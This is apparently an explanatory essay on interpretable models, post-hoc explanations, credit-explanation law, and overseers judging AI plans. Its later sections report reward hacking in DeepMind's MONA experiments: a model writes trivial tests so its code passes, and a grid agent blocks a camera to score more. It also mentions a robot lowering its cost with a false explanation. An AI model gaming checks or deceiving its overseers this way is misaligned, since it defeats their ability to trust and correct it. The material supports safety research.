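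One reply is that appeals to intuition can shield people from criticism. Someone with a weak argument can point to their intuition and track record, and when a critic finds the track record poor, they can insist that the critic engage with the argument. Another reply is that grandmasters are a favorable example, because they have won many games, which trained their intuition and also lets a novice confirm that they have it. A person with strong intuitions about events decades away has neither advantage.

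Kulveit accepts part of this. He thinks society would probably gain from somewhat more transparent reasoning, and suggests that people who rely on intuition say what it was trained on, as in "I played at the national level". A novice can check that claim without understanding the moves. In Go, the novice can also ask what would happen after a different move and watch the grandmaster win from there. The novice then learns that the grandmaster's move was better, but not why. This works only because a game of Go ends within hours.

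### Experiments on giving reasons

Psychologists have tested whether putting reasons into words can make people's judgements worse. Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. Students who analysed why they liked or disliked each jam agreed less with the experts than students who didn't. In a second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices were further from expert opinion than the control group's.

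A student who disagrees with an expert about jam isn't necessarily wrong. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues, in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), therefore measured whether people were happy with their own choices. They showed 43 women at the University of Virginia five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh, two captioned photographs of cats and a cartoon of animals in a balloon. One group wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the control group wrote about their degree and career plans. Each woman then chose a poster to take home, with no one watching. An average of about three and a half weeks later, a researcher phoned to ask whether they had hung it up and how much they liked it.

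| | Control group | Gave reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the Monet or the Van Gogh | 95% | 64% |
| Later satisfaction, everyone reached | 0.26 | −0.26 |
| Later satisfaction, less art education | 0.21 | −0.54 |
| Later satisfaction, more art education | 0.14 | −0.02 |

The satisfaction scores are standardised, so zero is about average. Wilson and colleagues think the appeal of a cat on a rope is easy to put into words, unlike that of a Monet. Women who were asked for reasons gave about twice as many for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, and their ratings closely followed the reasons they had written. The reasons then faded, and the women's usual taste came back.

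This resembles guidance, because people adopted the reasons they could state. But nobody was overseeing them. The researchers told the women they wouldn't have to hand in their reasons, and the experimenter put the sheets in a bin. So the effect can occur without an audience, and the experiment can't show what an audience would add.

The results for art education don't fit well with Nguyen's argument, which is about experts. Giving reasons did most of its harm among women who had taken few art courses. With so few participants, the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant, but an earlier study of political attitudes by Wilson and two other researchers found the same pattern. Knowledgeable people may have the vocabulary to state reasons that match their judgement. If so, the harm to experts comes less from explaining themselves than from having to do it in a layperson's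 terms.

Wilson and colleagues also expect giving reasons to be harmless when the plausible reasons are the real ones, as when choosing a can opener. They did not test long deliberation, since their task called for only half a page on each poster. The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making* describes a much longer process, Benjamin Franklin's method of listing pros and cons over three or four days before striking a balance.

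Experiments on "verbal overshadowing", which concern memory rather than preference, have found that describing a face can make it harder to recognise. In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a staged bank robbery. Those who then described the robber's face were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up than those who did an unrelated task. In *Registered replication report* (2014), Alogna and colleagues repeated the experiment in many laboratories. The drop was 4 points when people wrote the description straight after the video, and 16 points when they wrote it twenty minutes later.

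Giving reasons can also improve judgement, especially when people have to look for reasons against their own view. In experiments published in 1980, Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff had people answer general-knowledge questions and say how confident they were. Writing down a reason why the chosen answer might be wrong brought their confidence closer to their accuracy, but writing down a reason in its favour didn't help.

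In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that people are most likely to be self-critical when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to justify it to a well-informed audience that is interested in accuracy and hasn't revealed its own views. A Congress that has already announced its interest in ticket sales doesn't meet the last condition.

An overseer can also hold people to account for their results instead of their reasoning. Nguyen expects this to leave experts freer to choose how they reach those results. Welton Chang, Pavel Atanasov and colleagues tested the two approaches in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017). They randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both or neither. Forecasters who answered for their accuracy did better than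 those who answered for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those who answered for their reasoning shared more useful knowledge, which made other people's forecasts more accurate.

Forecasters are relatively easy to judge by results, because every question gets a definite answer within months. When results take decades, or people disagree about what counts as a good result, an overseer may have little to examine except the expert's reasons.

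### When oversight is worth its cost

O'Neill's remedy is "intelligent accountability". Professionals would still give an account of their successes and failures, but to independent judges with enough time and experience to assess it, and without reducing everything to standard indicators. Nguyen likewise prefers expert overseers, who are less likely to misunderstand. He adds that the public must then decide whether to trust the overseers, who may grow too close to the people they oversee. Regulators, for instance, sometimes hope to retire to a well-paid job in the industry they regulate.

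Nguyen would still keep public oversight. Philosophy departments once hired largely on an intuitive sense of who was "good at philosophy", which helped keep the profession white and male. Crude counts of who got the jobs exposed the bias, which the experts' own judgement had hidden. Nguyen thinks transparency is worth using when the stakes are high and corruption is likely.

He thinks it is particularly justified for COMPAS, a system that American courts have used to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developers had to choose between different conceptions of fairness, for example when deciding whether to use information about a defendant's social and economic position. That information makes the predictions more accurate but may lead to longer sentences for poorer defendants. The developers know how to build either version, but their training doesn't make them experts on which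 is fairer, so the public loses less expertise by asking them to explain the choice.

Nguyen recommends keeping most experts on a leash, "but a long and loose one". Outsiders should sometimes check their work for corruption and bias, but experts should otherwise be able to work without imagining how each decision would sound to a stranger.

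## Interpretable models and explained black boxes

Nguyen wants the public to be able to examine COMPAS, a system courts use to predict reoffending. A court could replace COMPAS with a model simple enough to read, or keep it and attach an explanation. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues for replacing it. She thinks that an explanation of a model nobody can read must sometimes be wrong, and that a readable model usually predicts about as well, at least when the data are a table of meaningful facts such as age and past convictions.

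### Reading the model itself

An algorithm called CORELS found the following rules in data from Broward County, Florida. They are a complete model for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested within two years.

1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
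4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Researchers call a model like this interpretable. Anyone can work out what it predicts for a given defendant, and can object that it flags every 19-year-old man, including those with no record. A reader still can't tell from the rules whether 23 is the right cutoff age, so even this model is only partly legible without the data behind it.

A black box is a model that people can't read, either because it is too complicated or because its owner keeps it secret. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and a secret formula, though Rudin believes people could follow the formula if the company published it. A large neural network is a black box even to someone who has every number in it. People usually explain a black box by running a second procedure after the model makes a decision, and the result is called a post-hoc explanation.

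Rudin gives two practical reasons to prefer the short list. COMPAS ignores how serious the current charge is, and judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but she suspects many don't know it's left out. A judge who had read the four lines above would know whether they included it. Long forms also lead to more typing errors. If clerks get 1% of entries wrong, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake.

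### What a readable model costs in accuracy

CORELS puts an explicit price on length. It searches for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

If the designer sets λ to 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS found it for the Broward County data in under a minute.

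On those data, the rules and COMPAS have similar rates of correct predictions and false alarms. This similarity is not very impressive, because neither predicts very well. In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid put the accuracy of COMPAS in the same county at about 65%. If most of what decides whether someone is arrested isn't in the data, a complicated model can't do much better than simple rules.

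Rudin's general argument builds on this. When data are limited and noisy, many different models predict almost equally well, and she calls this set of models a Rashomon set. A larger and more varied set is more likely to include a model that people can read. She presents this as a reason to expect readable models in many fields, not as proof that every field has one.

Interpretable models seem to match black boxes in credit scoring. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a competition to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well on the data. Her own team won a prize with an additive model, which scores each fact about a borrower separately and sums the scores. Banks seem to have reached a similar view. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) cites research finding that they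 tend to choose simpler models that are accurate enough.

Reading a model can even help people make it more accurate. Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid from inspection reports, repair tickets and cable records going back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. The team gained much more by reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them. A comparison on a fixed dataset doesn't measure this benefit.

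Benchmarks on fixed data still show that how much performance interpretable models lose varies a great deal. *XNNTab* (2025) compares three kinds of black box with two traditional readable models: logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs, and a decision tree, which asks a series of yes-or-no questions. It also tests a new neural network designed to be interpretable. The scores below are macro F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts rare categories as heavily as common ones. The dataset names are the paper's abbreviations.

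| Dataset | Best black box | Better of the two traditional models | XNNTab |
|---|---|---|---|
| AD | 0.815 | 0.787 | 0.795 |
| CH | 0.751 | 0.735 | 0.752 |
| CR | 0.716 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| SB | 0.957 | 0.921 | 0.948 |
| CO | 0.942 | 0.844 | 0.878 |
| GE | 0.638 | 0.448 | 0.634 |
| CA | 0.974 | 0.932 | 0.955 |

On five of the seven datasets, a traditional model comes within 0.05 of the best black box, but on GE it scores almost a third lower. Using a readable model therefore seems to lower the score only slightly in most cases, but not always, and someone choosing a model for a new problem has to try both kinds to learn the difference. The choice of readable model matters too. On CO, logistic regression scored only 0.476, and anyone who tried no other readable model would have greatly overestimated how much readability lowers the score.

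The newer network closes most of the gap, and *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) reports an even smaller one. Its model, KernelICL, averaged 82.88% accuracy on 55 datasets, within 0.2% of the opaque model it was based on. Each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, and a user can inspect the weights. But a neural network still determines which past cases count as similar to the new one. A refused borrower could learn that the model compared her with 30 people who defaulted, but not why it rated them as similar to her. Part of the recent progress therefore comes from accepting models that are less readable than four rules on a page.

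*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compares sixteen interpretable methods on 216 datasets and finds a different drawback. Methods that search for very compact models take much longer to train, which the paper calls an "interpretability tax". Rudin accepts the extra computing and analysts' time for important decisions, where the damage from a flawed model outweighs them.

Some researchers reject Rudin's position even for high-stakes uses. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* holds that many real problems are too hard for any intrinsically readable model. It cites an argument that doctors must use whatever gives patients the best results on average, even if the doctors can't follow how it works. Rudin would reply that she has worked on many problems in medicine, criminal justice and finance and has not found one that needed a black box. Her experience is useful evidence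 about tables of patient records, but less useful about scans.

### Images and text

Rudin concedes that neural networks have brought large gains for images, and that nobody has a clear definition of interpretability for them. A short rule about individual pixels would be useless because the same bird can appear anywhere in a photograph.

Rudin and her colleagues have built networks that classify a picture by comparing parts of it with parts of training pictures. To identify a clay-colored sparrow, such a network might compare the head, throat and feathers with those of sparrows in its training pictures, then add up the similarities. Rudin says these networks are about as accurate as the ones they were built from. The network computes its answer from the comparisons, so they aren't an explanation added afterwards. As with KernelICL, though, the network has learned its own measure of similarity,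 and a user who sees two matching throats can't tell whether the match was based on colour, texture or lighting.

Rudin's claim doesn't extend to systems that write, because nobody has a model that can draft a contract or debug a program and is also simple enough to read. A language model can describe how it reached an answer, but the description may be false. Since overseers of these systems can't choose a readable alternative, it matters a good deal how far they can trust post-hoc explanations.

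### How a feature attribution is computed

The most common post-hoc explanation is a feature attribution, which divides responsibility for one output among the inputs. Suppose a lender gives applicants 2 risk points for each €1,000 of debt and 3 for each missed payment, and refuses anyone who reaches 15. An applicant with €4,000 of debt and two missed payments gets 14 points, of which 8 are obviously due to the debt and 6 to the missed payments.

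Suppose the lender thinks debt and missed payments make each other worse, so it also adds their product to the score. With debt *d* in thousands of euros and *m* missed payments, the score is 2*d* + 3*m* + *dm*. The applicant gets another 8 points, which makes 22, and the lender refuses her. Those 8 points come from both facts together, and different methods divide them differently between debt and missed payments.

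*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several of these methods. The gradient measures how fast the score would rise if one input rose slightly. Here it is 2 + *m* for debt, or 4 points per €1,000, and 3 + *d* for missed payments, or 7 points per payment. A second method multiplies each gradient by the applicant's value for that input. A third, integrated gradients, averages each gradient along a straight path from a baseline applicant to the real one, then multiplies it by the difference between their values for that input. The popular method SHAP approximates Shapley values, which average what each input contributes when the inputs are added in every possible order. In this example, Shapley values and integrated gradients agree.

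| Method | Debt | Missed payments | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 4 per €1,000 | 7 per payment | |
| Gradient × input | 16 | 14 | 30 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, baseline with no debt and no missed payments | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Integrated gradients or Shapley, baseline with €4,000 of debt and no missed payments | 0 | 14 | 14 |

Every figure is correct, yet debt is the main reason for the refusal in the second and third rows and doesn't count at all in the last. The last two rows explain her lower score by comparing her with different applicants, first one with a clean record and then one with the same debts. An applicant told only "main reason: missed payments" doesn't know which comparison the lender made.

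Another method, LIME, fits a simple formula to the model's behaviour near one case. In this example the formula would be close to 4*d* + 7*m* − 8, which gives the right score for this applicant. For someone with no debt and no missed payments it gives −8, although the real score is 0.

Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is about stand-ins like this one. If a readable formula matched the black box everywhere, the lender could use the formula instead. So if the black box is too complicated for any readable formula to match, every readable stand-in must be wrong somewhere. She adds that if a tenth of the explanations are wrong, nobody can trust the rest. That seems too strong, because although a defendant can't tolerate even one wrong explanation, an engineer looking for faults can tolerate some false leads.

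The argument doesn't cover every explanation. "We would have accepted you with €2,000 of debt" is a counterfactual explanation, and it is true, because the score would have been 14. Anyone who can run the model can confirm it. Rudin has other objections to counterfactuals, including that they don't help a judge or lender take account of facts outside the database.

A stand-in can also match a model's outputs while misdescribing how it works. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple formula that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin thinks this was a mistake, because age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a formula that uses race can approximate the scores of a model that doesn't use it. A large part of her complaint is that nobody outside the company, including her, knows whether COMPAS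 uses race.

### Testing whether explanations track the model

For images, a feature attribution is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether these maps depend on the model at all. They replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output end, until all of them were random. Then they compared the maps before and after.

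Guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps no matter how much of the network was random. The plain gradient and GradCAM maps changed, as they should. For integrated gradients and gradient × input, the pattern of pixels counting for and against the answer became unrelated to the original map almost immediately. The outline of the bird in the picture stayed visible, though, because both methods multiply by the input. Someone judging by eye could easily have accepted a map from a partly random network as a good explanation of a working one.

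In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so the network could only memorise them and did no better than guessing on new images. The maps from guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the image. Adebayo and colleagues compare such maps to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

Later work disputes how much a failure proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the results depend on the task. Its images contain two objects, only one of which determines the label, so a good map should highlight that one. Guided backpropagation passes this version of the test. Perhaps the bird's outline mattered in the original pictures, and a map that traced it was partly right by luck. Passing doesn't prove much either, since a map can change when the weights change and still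 be wrong both times. The same paper points out that nobody knows the correct map for an ordinary photograph.

Even an accurate saliency map may explain very little. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other showing the evidence that it is a flute. The maps look nearly the same because they show which parts of the image the network used, but not how it used them.

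Explanation methods also disagree on real models, as they do in the loan example. In 2022 Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues applied several popular methods to the same models, including some trained on COMPAS and German credit data, and found that the methods often ranked different features as most important. The data scientists they interviewed had encountered such disagreements in their work and had no principled way to settle them.

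This gives an institution some freedom to pick its reasons. For example, a lender that must explain its refusals but may choose the method can use whichever attribution sounds most respectable without lying. The methods can still help with debugging. Rudin describes a network for reading X-rays that had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which identified the type of machine rather than the patient's illness. She says even a post-hoc explanation would have exposed that.

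### What the law makes lenders explain

Since the 1970s, American lenders that refuse credit have had to give their reasons in an adverse-action notice. According to *Towards algorithm auditing*, companies such as FICO comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act by listing reasons, generally four at most. Such a list is easy to read, but when a model uses a hundred inputs, the choice of attribution method and baseline may determine which four appear.

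The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people subject to automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in February 2025. In that case, a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a Vienna court had earlier held that the customer was entitled to see her data, the formula and the values that went into it.

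The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) gave a different answer. According to its summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because it isn't a concise or intelligible explanation. A counterfactual explanation, which tells her how far different data would have changed the result, could be appropriate. If the company claims a trade secret, it must show the material to a court or regulator, which then decides how much she may see.

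In 2018 Rudin complained that the GDPR left it unclear whether an explanation had to be accurate. The court's words "actually applied" seem to require accuracy, which would rule out a reason the company made up afterwards. But the court also wants the explanation to be short and simple, which conflicts with accuracy when the model is complicated. Counterfactuals probably come closest to meeting both requirements. Their drawback is that they also show people what to change. Rudin thinks this is fine if the score is well designed, because whatever raises the score should also make someone a better borrower. Paying off a debt does that, but cancelling an unused credit card may not.

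Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people seriously affected by a decision the right to ask the organisation using a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right's starting date is unclear. In July 2026 the EU postponed the main rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, delays only the first three sections of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so the right appears to have applied since 2 August 2026. But the EU also delayed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so an organisation could argue that the right covers no systems until December 2027.

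Borrowers may not need Article 86 in any case, because it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Górski argues that the Consumer Credit Directive does provide it. The directive entitles consumers to a clear explanation of an automated creditworthiness assessment, including its logic and its effect on the decision.

Górski doubts that technical explanations of any kind will help. In studies he cites, lawyers struggled to understand the output of LIME, SHAP and similar methods. He wants lenders to justify their decisions instead, with the facts of the case, the relevant law and an argument connecting them. He points out that nobody asks a judge to report which neurons fired, and that a judgment can be sound whatever mood the judge was in.

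A justification is enough when the borrower can check the decision herself, as she could if the law barred loans above some ratio of debt to income. But lenders have a lot of discretion. If the model refused her because of where she shops, and the bank then found a respectable argument for the refusal based on her income, she would be disputing a reason that played no part in the decision. Nguyen's doctor, who decides by instinct and then writes down an official reason, does much the same thing as the bank.

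All these laws require a legible account of a decision, but none requires the lender to use a legible method to make it. A lender with a simple model will, however, find an honest account much easier to write. Rudin suggests going further by forbidding black boxes in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. By design, this rule would not reduce accuracy. A milder version would make anyone introducing a black box report how well interpretable models do on the same task, so that the buyer could see how much better the black box performs, if at all. Either rule could plausibly have removed COMPAS from the Broward County courts. But these rules would not affect a language model that plans a company's logistics or writes its software, because there is no interpretable model to compare it with.

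## Good plans an overseer would not have approved

Even when nobody can interpret a model, an overseer can read each plan it proposes and reject those that seem unlikely to work. But she might also reject good plans. The usual example is AlphaGo's Move 37, from the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world. Top players thought the move was a blunder and saw that it was brilliant only after the game. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) point out in *MONA* that a human overseer could not have predicted how much the move would help.

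The experts knew the rules and could see the whole board, and the move was a single stone. They could also understand it afterwards. But they couldn't tell beforehand that it would work, and an overseer has to decide beforehand.

Suppose an ordinary move wins 50% of the time and a strange one wins 60%. An overseer rates the ordinary move correctly but expects the strange one to win only 35% of the time, so she approves the ordinary move and gives up 10 percentage points. If she had expected 55% from the strange move, she would still have underrated it, but she would have approved it and lost nothing. In general, this loss, which is one part of the legibility tax, is the actual value of the best plan on offer minus the actual value of the plan the overseer rates highest.

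Winning is a reliable measure of good play in Go, so a strange move that keeps winning is a good move. Farquhar and colleagues note that most tasks don't have such a reliable measure. If a model earns a high reward with a plan nobody understands, it may have found a good strategy that people had missed or a flaw in the scoring. They don't think we can count on overseers to tell which.

### Recognising a plan and devising one

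How often overseers lose good plans depends on whether people can recognise a good plan that they couldn't have devised. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thinks they can't in the cases that matter most. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list he wrote in 2022 of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. An AI that is smarter than us in some field will consider options we wouldn't, and we can't foresee all the consequences of what it proposes.
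2. Those consequences come about through the real world, which is huge and which we only partly understand. So we can't inspect a plan and determine whether its consequences will be good.
3. We want the AI's plan because the AI has worked out something we didn't know, at the very least that these steps lead to the result we want. Our own knowledge is therefore not enough to work out everything the plan will do.
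4. So no plan can be powerful enough to save the world from dangerous AI and also simple enough for people to check before they carry it out.

He illustrates this with an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century who saw an accurate design for one still wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics they have never heard of.

Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He calls the claim that people couldn't check such plans "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He says that he is stating most of his disagreements without argument, but his case can be pieced together from several of them:

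1. In almost every field of research and development, people find it much easier to check a solution than to produce one.
2. AI systems will be able to do a lot of useful work of this kind, such as suggesting ideas and finding the problems in them, before they are catastrophically dangerous.
3. No single plan has to save the world. Overseers can make the world a good deal safer with many smaller pieces of work.

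He also doubts that AI systems will know things in a wholly alien way. Much of their scientific knowledge may come from explicit reasoning and experiment that a human scientist would recognise.

A lot depends on his first premise. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later post by someone who disagrees with him, identifies the ease of checking as their main disagreement. If its author changed that one belief and worked through its implications, most of his other views about AI would resemble Christiano's.

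Yudkowsky overstates how much an overseer usually needs to understand. A publisher can't foresee all the effects of publishing a novel, and she couldn't have written it, but she can often tell that it is good. She only needs to rank it correctly against the other manuscripts.

However, much of the checking in research and development is done by trying things out. Chemists run the reaction, and engineers load the beam until it breaks. Someone in the thirteenth century could check that an air conditioner cools the room by switching it on, without knowing any physics. A legibility requirement rules out this kind of checking, because the overseer has to decide before she sees any results. Someone judging a Go move without playing on needs to be nearly as good as the player who found it. So Christiano's R&D experience probably overstates how well people can judge a plan on paper.

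That experience also comes mostly from colleagues who were trying to help. Yudkowsky remarks that you couldn't fully check the plans of a human as smart as yourself who wanted to fool you. A buyer can quickly see that a program does its job, but finding a security hole that the programmer hid on purpose may take longer than writing the program did. More time and well-informed critics help. Fooling the reviewer is probably easier than doing good work if the review lasts five minutes, but good work may often be easier if the review lasts months.

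Christiano seems right about work that an overseer can test in small pieces, and Yudkowsky about large plans that nobody can try out first. Farquhar and colleagues take a position between them. They expect people to find evaluating plans easier than making them, but also expect AI systems to eventually find plans that even well-equipped overseers can't evaluate.

### What a robot pays to be understood

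A robot that works alongside people often knows things its supervisor doesn't, so its best plan may look foolish to her. It can do what she expects, which robotics researchers call an explicable plan, or do what is best and explain why. *Balancing Explicability and Explanations*, by Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati (2017), presents a method for trading off these options during planning. According to *AI Challenges in Human-Robot Cognitive Teaming* (2017), explaining sometimes takes too much communication, and sometimes the robot has no explicable plan.

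In the version described in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), the robot picks the plan and the explanation that together minimise

cost of carrying out the plan + cost of giving the explanation + penalty for whatever still looks wrong to the observer.

Suppose a robot has to reach a room in a damaged building. The supervisor's map shows rubble in the short corridor and in front of a side door, but a crew has cleared both. The robot needs five minutes to convince her that the short corridor is the best way, because it has to correct several errors on her map. It can justify the side door in one minute by correcting only one error. If the robot does something she thinks is a mistake, she stops it, and they lose twelve minutes.

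| Plan | Travel | Explanation | Penalty | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short corridor, no explanation | 10 | 0 | 12 | 22 |
| Short corridor, explained | 10 | 5 | 0 | 15 |
| Side door, explained | 12 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Long way round, as she expects | 16 | 0 | 0 | 16 |

The robot should take the side door, which is a good route and quick to explain, though it is neither the quickest route nor the one the supervisor expected. Being understood adds three minutes to the ten the robot would have taken without a supervisor. If it could explain the short corridor in less than three minutes, it should go that way instead.

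This is a useful way to think about the tradeoff, but it covers only the easier cases. The supervisor disagrees with the robot because her map is old, and she reaches the same conclusion once she has the new facts. Lee Sedol already had all the facts about the board. Explaining Move 37 to him before the game continued would have required putting into words the kind of intuition that Jan Kulveit's grandmaster can't convey to the novice. The thirteenth-century buyer would need a course in physics. In those cases, explaining the plan may take so much effort that the planner should always do what the observer expects.

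None of the three costs depends on whether the explanation is true, so a robot could lower its total to about eleven minutes by inventing a one-line false explanation about the short corridor. The designer therefore has to limit the robot to true statements, which is fairly easy when the explanations are corrections to a map and much harder when they are paragraphs of English.

### Training on approval instead of results

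Reinforcement learning may teach a language model plans that no overseer would have thought of. Many researchers are trying to help overseers understand more strategies by giving them better tools. MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a method from Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, instead tries to keep the model to strategies that human experts can understand.

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives each action credit for everything that follows. It looks for the actions that maximise

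*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward for the action itself, *r*₁ is the reward for the next step and so on, and *γ* is a number no greater than 1 that can make later rewards count for less. An action can therefore earn credit for a success many steps later, even if nobody knows how it helped. This is how a program can learn a move like Move 37, and how a model can learn a multi-step reward hack, in which an early step sets up a later one and together they earn a reward that neither would have earned alone.

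MONA looks for the actions that maximise

*r*₀ + *A*

where *A* is the overseer's approval, meaning her estimate of how useful the action will be later on. Later rewards drop out. The model can still learn long plans, but only if the overseer can see the point of each step as the model takes it. In the terms used here, MONA puts a legibility requirement into the reward.

The main experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small language model from 2024. Given a programming problem, the model first wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. A second model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. The first model then wrote a program, and its reward depended mostly on how many of its own tests the program passed. The reward for the tests had a tenth as much weight as the reward for the program. Farquhar and colleagues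 trained the model ten times with ordinary reinforcement learning and ten times with MONA, using the same scores for both methods.

Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both earn the full 0.1 for correctness. The model's program passes 70% of the thorough tests and all of the trivial ones. Ignoring a penalty for long programs, ordinary training gives the thorough tests a reward of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 and the trivial tests 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so the model learns to write trivial tests. Under MONA, both sets of tests get 0.1, so training doesn't favor the trivial ones.

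After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained model answered a list-sorting problem by writing the same test ten times, using the already sorted list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its program then returned the list unchanged. The MONA model wrote a program that sorts. Ordinary training ended with higher observed reward, but its programs did worse on good tests that the researchers had held back. Both models had tried such tricks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them.

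An overseer who looked only at the scores would have chosen the wrong model. But Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers told it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement, and they suspect that this affected what it learned. A more important limitation is that the task contained a hack for ordinary training to find but, as far as anyone knows, no excellent, hard-to-understand solution for MONA to miss. The experiment therefore measures what an overseer gains by refusing plans she doesn't understand, but provides almost no evidence about what she loses. In a separate experiment on loan decisions, ordinary training also taught a model to use information it should have ignored, and MONA did not.

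### Why approval must not depend on results

Letting the overseer see how an action turns out before approving it would undo MONA. If the overseer in the programming task approved tests only after seeing how the program did on them, the trivial tests would earn more approval than the thorough ones, just as they did in ordinary training. Farquhar and colleagues tried a milder version, in which a fixed copy of the model finished the task and the result determined the approval, and the reward hacking came back.

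They describe several ways to decide on approval, from safest to least safe. In the safest, the overseer approves an action only if it would help her finish the task in her own way. Slightly less strictly, she approves it if she can see how it would help the AI finish the task, which they think will often be right. She could also rely on better predictions than her own, such as those from a research team or a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. In the least safe, she rewards actions based on their actual results, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

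Consulting better predictors is the most promising way to get some good plans approved. Approval happens during training, so a team could spend weeks on a single decision, and experts given that long to study Move 37 might well have approved it. But predictors can also foresee a reward hack. Traders in a market might bet that trivial tests would lead to a high score, and the overseer would then approve those tests without knowing why they would score well.

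MONA also leaves the overseer open to persuasion. The MONA paper proves, in a simplified causal model, that the agent has no incentive to influence later rewards but does have one to influence the approval it gets now, for instance by making a human rater think an action will turn out well. The researchers allow the model to explain an action before the overseer judges it, and say this makes reward hacking within a single step more likely. So MONA protects against plans whose parts look harmless but add up to something bad, but a single bad step with a convincing explanation can still get through. The researchers suggest making the steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately and using other methods to improve her judgement.

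### When the overseer is often wrong

Farquhar and colleagues tested poor approval in a computer game played on a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole. The designers want the agent to push one box into the hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a box going in. Each box in the hole earns 1 point, and each step subtracts 0.01. If the agent pushes one box in after five steps, it scores 0.95. If it takes fifteen steps to block the camera with a box and then push both boxes in, it scores 1.85. An agent that plans far enough ahead learns to block the camera.

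To imitate an overseer, the researchers calculated how good each situation was for a player who always did the right thing, then added random errors. When approval was accurate, an agent that looked only one step ahead did what the designers wanted. As the errors grew, that agent failed more often, and the agent had to plan several steps ahead by itself to do well. If it planned too far ahead, it went back to blocking the camera. Even with large errors, the agent did well without cheating at some intermediate planning distance.

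This is encouraging, but the researchers could find that distance because they knew what cheating looked like and could count it. The agent also cheated more with very inaccurate approval than with no approval, though without approval it needed to plan further ahead to finish the task.

The errors in this test were also random, whereas Yudkowsky's list describes human raters' errors as systematic. An overseer who can't see the point of strange moves will underrate nearly all of them, so the agent will miss the same kind of good plan every time, rather than some of every kind as it would with random errors. A planning distance long enough for the agent to discover those plans would also let it discover hacks.

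The only later test among the studies considered here is small. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced the calculated approval with approval learned from examples. One statistical model estimated the chance that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to cheating, and the approval was the difference between the two estimates. The table compares the best of these runs with the results that Farquhar and colleagues released for the same game.

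| | Ordinary training | MONA, accurate approval | MONA, best learned approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
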